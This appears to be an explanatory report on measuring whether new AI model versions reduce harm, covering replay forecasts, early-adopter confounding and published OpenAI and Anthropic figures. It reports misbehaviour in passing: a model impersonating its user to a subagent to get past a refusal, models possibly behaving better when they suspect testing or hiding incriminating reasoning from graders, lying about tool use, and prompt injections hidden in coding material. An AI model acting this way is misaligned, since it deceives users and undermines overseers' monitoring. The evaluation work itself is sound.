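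The old model has to be replayed too, because a replay never matches the real product exactly. Comparing the new model's replay with the old model's live logs would mix the effect of those mismatches with the effect of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares two replays, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both answer old GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, it should expect one false alarm on average even if the models are identical.

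Comparing two replays cancels the mismatches only if they affect both models equally. If web search works badly in the replay, for example, a model that searches more often will be more affected.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. The grader flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. Because both models had the same tasks, this comparison avoids a bias possible in live logs, where the first employees to try Astra might have given it unusually risky work.

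However, a model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This is reassuring, though a model might suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' coding work differs from outside use.

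This seems to be less of a problem in ordinary chat. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, and it labeled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with what happened after release. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

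The researchers also checked whether replay correctly predicted if harm rates would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues attribute these figures to GPT-5.4, but the figures cover all three releases.

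The percentages come from only 13 cases, of which replay got 12 right and the difficult prompts got seven right. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the test predicted no change. A team also doesn't know before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Across all 27 cases, replay's advantage was much smaller, with 20 right compared with 16 for the difficult prompts.

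GPT-5.4 was the strictest test. The researchers registered their first forecasts in early March 2026, around the time of the release. They then improved the replay, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the real rates the next day. So they made the final forecasts after the release but before seeing the results. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

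| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it missed a similar increase in calculator hacking and predicted a large fall instead.

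For GPT-5.4, replay's average score was no better than that of assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue, although replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. When a rate has changed little, the previous rate is already a close estimate, and replay adds errors of its own.

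Some of those errors were similar for both models. For harassment, the replay gave rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Applying the replay's 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate than 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

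OpenAI has since changed the method further. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, estimates from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the later measurements, because of the changes to the method.

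### Splitting a change into two parts

Replay can also help explain why the harm rate changed after a release. In Williams and colleagues' notation, *X*→*Y* means that model *X* answers prompts taken from conversations with model *Y*. A prompt here is the whole conversation up to the sampled message. If *r* is the harm rate, *X* the new model and *Y* the old one, then:

*r*(*X*→*X*) − *r*(*Y*→*Y*) = [*r*(*X*→*Y*) − *r*(*Y*→*Y*)] + [*r*(*X*→*X*) − *r*(*X*→*Y*)]

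**Total change = model part + prompt part**

The model part is the new model's rate on old prompts minus the old model's rate on the same prompts. The prompt part is the new model's rate on new prompts minus its rate on old ones. In the first week of the invented example, the new model's rate is 33.9 on new prompts and 19.5 on old ones, compared with the old model's 27.9 before the release. The model part is 19.5 − 27.9 = −8.4, and the prompt part is 33.9 − 19.5 = +14.4. Allowing for rounding, they add up to an increase of 6.1, even though the model has become safer.

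Before release, replay can measure how much the model itself changes harm rates, but measuring the effect of different prompts requires conversations with the new model. The researchers replayed prompts from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared its answers to the two sets. They also compared its replayed answers to the GPT-5.4 prompts with its real replies, which shows how much error comes from the replay's imperfect copy of the product.

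The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with a different system from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

A 2.5-fold error is still large for a team that wants to know whether a version is safer. If the new model halves the harm rate but the prompts raise it 2.5-fold, the logged rate will rise by 25%. Chance may account for some of the error in rare categories, though. At the forecast rate for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain only two or three cases.

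The prompt part includes early-adopter confounding and every other change in use, such as new customers, exams, news events, and existing users trying tasks that the old model couldn't do. The earlier replies in each conversation also differ, because the new model wrote them. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers before the analysis, so the prompts alone can't show whether different people were writing or the same people had changed what they asked.

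The split also depends on which prompts the team uses to compare the models. The team could instead replay the new version's first conversations on the old model. In the example, the old model would have a harm rate of 48.5 on those prompts and the new one has 33.9, so the model part would be −14.5. This is the effect on the people who have switched. The 48.5 estimates their harm rate on the old version, which is missing from the logs. The estimate is imperfect because users wrote some of those messages only in response to the new model.

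### The first week is missing

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates from day 7 to day 21 after release, 12 to 26 March 2026. They chose this window before seeing the results, so they didn't pick it to make the forecasts look good. But they don't explain why they left out the first week, when the user mix is likely to be most unusual. They may have wanted to let the rollout finish or give use time to settle. Either would be a sensible reason when testing a forecast of ordinary use.

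Starting on day 7 can make a replay look more accurate. In the invented example, the forecast of 19.5 is too low by a factor of 1.7 in week one, 1.4 in week two and 1.2 in week three. The forecast is the same each week, but the error shrinks because later adopters make the new version's users more like the old version's. The 2.5-times figure therefore doesn't put an upper bound on early-adopter confounding in GPT-5.4's first week.

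For the earlier releases, the researchers sampled conversations from launch day onwards. But the samples covered four weeks for GPT-5.1, more than seven for GPT-5.2 and almost 14 for GPT-5, so the first week was only a small part of each.

A later window can also bring in people who were slow to switch. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, the day before GPT-5.4's window opened. The paper doesn't show where GPT-5.1's users went, but if people attached to that model moved to GPT-5.4, they would have arrived around the time the measurement began. This might help explain why GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance at three times the forecast rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because differences in prompts never caused an error of more than about 2.5 times.

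A company could show whether early adopters skew its estimates by publishing the first week's harm rates separately. It could also replay prompts from the first and fourth weeks on the same model with the same settings. Any difference in harm rates too large to be chance would come from the prompts.

### Harm rates also vary within one version's life

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that misbehaviour in the median category varied more during a single model's deployment than between models.

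Early-adopter confounding would produce such variation, but so could the changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time. The researchers therefore can't attribute the variation to users.

Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over almost 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A category with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would have one or two cases in a typical week, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero.

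The researchers also dropped weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations. This removes some of the noisiest data, but in a slow rollout it could remove the first week too, when few people have switched. GPT-5.4 isn't in the weekly comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations. For their own forecasts, they sampled conversations from a long period, which covers more kinds of use but may be less similar to what people ask in the weeks after the release.

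### What a replay leaves out

A replay doesn't capture how the new model changes what people ask, because it stops after one reply. In real use, someone whose request the new model refuses may rephrase it, and someone who finds the model sympathetic may confide more. These reactions are part of the version effect. Suppose a replay correctly finds 30% fewer harmful replies per message, but the new version leads people to send twice as many messages. The total number of harmful replies would rise by 40%. A randomised holdout would detect this increase.

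Replays can miss harms that develop over long conversations, because the old model writes every reply except the last. For example, a replay can't show a new model gradually becoming more flattering over 20 replies. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts covered average rates across ordinary traffic. OpenAI's separate tests with simulated users cover long conversations, but they don't measure how common harm is in real use.

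OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this in the calculation. That wouldn't help if the failure depends on a feature that doesn't appear in any old conversation.

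**New kinds of misbehaviour.** The researchers found that their auditor would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in this traffic, and it was fairly common, so the test gives little evidence of how well the auditor would find rarer misbehaviour.

The ChatGPT study excluded Enterprise accounts, requests through OpenAI's developer interface, and coding sessions in Codex, so its rates don't apply to most business and developer use. It also covered only Thinking models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI routed some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations where vulnerable people were most at risk.

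OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which piloted these forecasts for disallowed content, describes them as covering only the model. OpenAI expected its other safeguards to make real rates lower. However, the card's harassment forecast was about 47 per 100,000 replies, and the later study measured 63 in real use. Errors in the replay can therefore be larger than the effect of the safeguards.

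Neither live logs nor replays record whether a person acted on a harmful reply outside the chat. Following up with users could reveal this for live conversations, but not for replays, because those users never saw the new model's reply.

Replaying the actions of AI agents is also difficult, because agents edit files and use other software, and an unreleased model could do real damage with access to live systems. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the results of those actions. In a test with coding tasks, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one at first mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had a copy of the code, the original session and records of similar actions.

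### Can outside auditors do this with public conversations?

Only OpenAI has its recent private conversations, so it tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The resulting rate estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

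OpenAI's graders had access to the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat works much less well for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Errors in the six categories most related to such work were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

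Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged the replies and may have favoured OpenAI's models, although using another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety test, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

Every model gets the same WildChat prompts, so early-adopter confounding can't affect these comparisons. But the prompts come largely from early adopters of AI, who were using chatbots in 2023 and 2024 and were willing to make their conversations public. People with sensitive problems may well not have taken part. A version that looks safer on WildChat could therefore be worse for someone who now turns to a chatbot in a crisis, and an outside auditor would need the company's own data to check this.

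## How far do published figures show that a new version reduced harm?

AI companies can often show that a new version gives better replies than the old one, but they have much less evidence that it reduced harm to users. The main figures from 2025 and 2026 measure the model's behaviour, and most were published without the details an outsider would need to rule out differences in who used each version as the explanation for the improvement.

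### OpenAI's 65 to 80% reduction

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. Three weeks later it announced that undesired responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80%. A response counts as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written guides, for example because it affirms a delusion.

OpenAI made three comparisons that are easy to confuse. The table shows how much undesired responses fell in each. For the hard test prompts, OpenAI published the share of responses that passed, so the table gives reductions in the share that failed.

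| | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Hard test prompts, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI says it observed the 65 to 80% reductions "in production traffic as we launched the new model", which suggests that it compared real conversations before and after the update. The baseline, according to a footnote, is the version released on 15 August. But OpenAI doesn't report which weeks it compared, how many conversations it sampled or the margin of error. It also gives the reductions without the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could be from 30% of responses to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%.

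Early-adopter confounding is probably small here, because OpenAI updated the default model and its users got the new version without choosing it. People who had picked a different model are an exception, because OpenAI routed some of their sensitive conversations to the new version. The live figure understates the improvement if those conversations were harder than average and overstates it if they were easier.

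Changes over time are a bigger concern. The August version was in use during the end of the summer holidays and the start of the school year, while the new one had been out for only 24 days when OpenAI announced the results. For mental health, OpenAI measured the rate of undesired responses within challenging mental health conversations, so the rate wouldn't fall just because fewer people were in distress, but it would fall if those conversations became less severe.

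That shift would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Suppose the old model mishandled 40% of responses in acute crises and 5% in milder conversations, and each kind made up half the total, for an overall rate of 22.5%. For the change in mix alone to cut that rate by 65%, acute crises would have to fall from 50% of conversations to about 8%. If they fell to 40%, which is more plausible, the new model itself would still have reduced the rate by about 59%. The responses therefore probably did improve a lot, at least by OpenAI's standards, though the exact figure is uncertain.

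Those standards also limit what the figures can show, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. A model can improve more at satisfying a guide's wording than at helping people, and an automated grader that follows the same guide may not detect the difference.

The self-harm figure is also less specific to the new model than the other two. OpenAI observed the 65% reduction as it introduced both the improved model and additional safeguards, so the figure reflects their combined effect. It is still useful for judging ChatGPT as a product, but it doesn't show how much the new model contributed.

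### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

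The shares of messages were lower, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.03% for emotional attachment. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also counts implicit ones, so dividing one by the other wouldn't show how many such messages each person sent.

These figures show how many people a bad response might affect, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people would have been in distress even without ChatGPT. A fall in the shares after a release would not prove that the new version had helped, because people might have stopped confiding in it.

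### Clinicians' ratings and hard tests

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This comparison doesn't depend on which users chose which model, so early-adopter confounding doesn't affect it. But it covers the whole change from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5, so it can't confirm the 65% improvement over the August model, which the October update replaced.

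The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, which may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose each verdict has a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time. If undesired responses really fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of about half instead of three-quarters. Some disagreements may reflect reasonable differences of opinion, though, in which case there is no single correct verdict.

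The hard test prompts have the opposite problem. OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it favours the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that the old model fails, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time, which looks like a 90% reduction in failures.

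The tests can still show real improvements in the areas they cover because both versions face the same prompts. The October version did better on 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content in the addendum and slightly worse on extremism. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. By March 2026, its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reported separate results for challenging and representative prompts.

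The October gains also did not carry over reliably to the next model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.2 system card that GPT-5.1 had scored lower on the tests for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and that GPT-5.2 improved on them.

### A rise in rated Claude conversations

In the best-known trend from live use at Anthropic, the risk of harm increased. Sharma and colleagues studied 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, rated for disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, values or actions. Disempowerment potential rose most sharply around the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10%.

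The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. They applied the same graders and instructions to every month, so a change in grading can't explain the rise.

The study compares months rather than model versions, and each month's sample can include several models. The order in which people switched models therefore matters less than who was using Claude and who was leaving ratings.

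The rise within the six riskiest topics shows that a change in topic mix wasn't the whole cause, but how people use the model can also change within a broad topic. "Relationships" might include both planning a first date and leaving a violent partner, and a shift from the first to the second would raise the topic's rate.

Nor could the researchers tell whether the growing signs of vulnerability came from greater openness or from a change in who left ratings.

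Better models could also have changed which conversations people rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month. Of these, 600 are complaints about wrong answers or broken code, and 40 of the other 400 have disempowerment potential, so the rate is 4%. A more capable model then halves the number of complaints. There are still 40 conversations with disempowerment potential, but now out of 700, so the rate rises by 43% to 5.7%. This could also happen within a single topic, so the check on topics doesn't rule it out.

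People who submit ratings are thus a selected group of Claude users, and they also choose which conversations to rate. Conversations with disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Suppose 3% of all conversations carry this risk, and people start out equally likely to rate any conversation. If they become twice as likely to rate the risky ones, perhaps because they like a new model's agreement more, the risky share of rated conversations rises to 5.8%, while the share in ordinary use is still 3%.

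The gradual rise is evidence against a model release as the sole cause mainly if most people switched to the new models at once. If they switched over several months, the monthly rate would rise gradually even if the new models had an immediate effect on each person who switched. Monthly rates for each model would help distinguish these possibilities, though early-adopter confounding could affect the comparison.

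The study comes closest to measuring actual harm when users describe what happened to them. Some said, for example, that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, or that they had acted on a conspiracy theory it had endorsed. In the rated sample, such accounts became more common in summer 2025 and less common at the end of the period. They leave out anyone who didn't return to the conversation to describe the result, or who never realised that a belief was false.

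The study is good evidence that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations, but it is not good evidence that Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 made Claude more harmful, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Misbehaviour during Anthropic's internal use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes worked around restrictions to finish what a user had asked for. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use found this in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judges the rate to be "probably below that of Claude Mythos 5", an earlier model, but gives no figure for Mythos 5.

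In one case, a user who wanted to publish a code review wrote "post". A subagent, a second AI working under Fable 5.1's direction, refused to act without the user's own instruction. Fable 5.1 then started another subagent with a message in which it posed as the user and falsely claimed that the user had written the review. A safeguard called auto mode blocked the command. The incident is evidence of bad behaviour, but it did no harm outside the system, so counting such incidents doesn't measure how much harm occurred.

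Early-adopter confounding could easily affect this comparison. The first employees to use an unreleased model may be testing it, and the monitored traffic includes evaluations as well as ordinary work. Fable 5.1 could look worse than it is if evaluations made up a larger share of its traffic than of Mythos 5's, or better than it is if its first users gave it simpler tasks.

The monitoring has also changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending it to most other internal use of the company's frontier models as agents. Suppose monitoring first covers a million completions with 100 incidents, then adds a million from safer work with 20 incidents. The rate falls from 0.010% to 0.006%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the figures for the two models cover the same kinds of use.

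Anthropic says Fable 5.1 may misrepresent users' wishes to subagents slightly more often than before, but notes that changes to its safeguards and instructions could be responsible. The same caution should apply to the apparent improvement.

A test in the same system card shows that the version named in a result may not have produced most of the replies. Attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read. They succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, with both models reasoning before they answered. But a cybersecurity filter had redirected 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests aren't a fair sample either, because they include only those the filter didn't redirect. A harm rate for Fable 5.1 in live use would also need to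 separate the two models' replies.

### Is GPT-6 Astra better aligned?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is the replay of employee coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison avoids early-adopter confounding, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm in live use.

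The grader may also miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Suppose the grader relies partly on that reasoning and catches 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. The 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra would then mean about 91 and 57 real cases, a reduction of 38% instead of 53%. Worse detection would explain the entire difference only if the grader caught Astra's severe misbehaviour at less than half the rate it caught Sol's.

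*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, accepts that Astra is safer than Sol in everyday use but objects to calling it more "aligned" on the basis of such tests. In a separate test that tempted the models to attack security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. According to the commentary, a reduction of half to three-quarters would have been reassuring, but a fall to zero raises the worry that Astra recognised the trap. This is speculative, but a model that behaves well because it expects to be caught may behave differently when it doesn't.

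### When scores change but the cause is unclear

OpenAI has estimated live rates of misbehaviour for five successive ChatGPT models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, using roughly 200,000 or more conversations for each. That is enough to compare common kinds of misbehaviour, but not rare ones. If a new model cut a rate of 10 per 100,000 by 30%, 200,000 conversations with each model would contain about 20 cases for the old model and 14 for the new one, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. The live rates that Williams and colleagues published for the GPT-5 series also reflect changes in how people used the model, as well as changes in the model itself.

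*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a smaller study of AI agents that conduct interviews, reports such uncertainty candidly. The researchers compared quality scores and critical failures in the two batches of interviews before and after each of several releases, and adjusted for how strict each reviewer was. After one large release, the pattern could have meant either that the update fixed old faults and introduced a new one, or that a defect in the recordings had affected the scores.

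The largest lasting shift in quality came around 1 June 2026, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live system. The researchers suggest that the update's effects took time to appear, that someone changed the system without recording it, or that different people were being interviewed, but they can't tell which from their records. A company that looked only at the weeks around each release would have missed this shift, and one that released a new version on 1 June would probably have attributed the shift to that version.

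### The claims side by side

| Claim | Comparison | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 65 to 80% fewer undesired responses in sensitive conversations | Live traffic on the updated default model and August's version; sampling details unpublished | Responses probably improved a lot by OpenAI's standards; the exact size is uncertain |
| OpenAI: 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings of responses in serious mental health situations | Better responses than GPT-4o's; no estimate of the October update alone |
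| OpenAI: higher scores on hard prompts | Both versions on tests built around existing models' failures | Improvement on known weaknesses, not in average use |
| Sharma and colleagues: disempowerment potential rose | Rated Claude conversations, month by month | A rise among rated conversations; no effect of any one version |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 probably works around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 | Monitored internal use; no rate given for Mythos 5 | Such behaviour was rare in monitored use; weak evidence of improvement |
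| OpenAI: Astra received about half as many severe flags as Sol | Replay of the same employee coding tasks | Fewer detected problems on those tasks; no live harm rate |
| *Reliability of AI Agents*: interview quality shifted around 1 June | Reviewers' scores over time | A change in quality with no identified cause |
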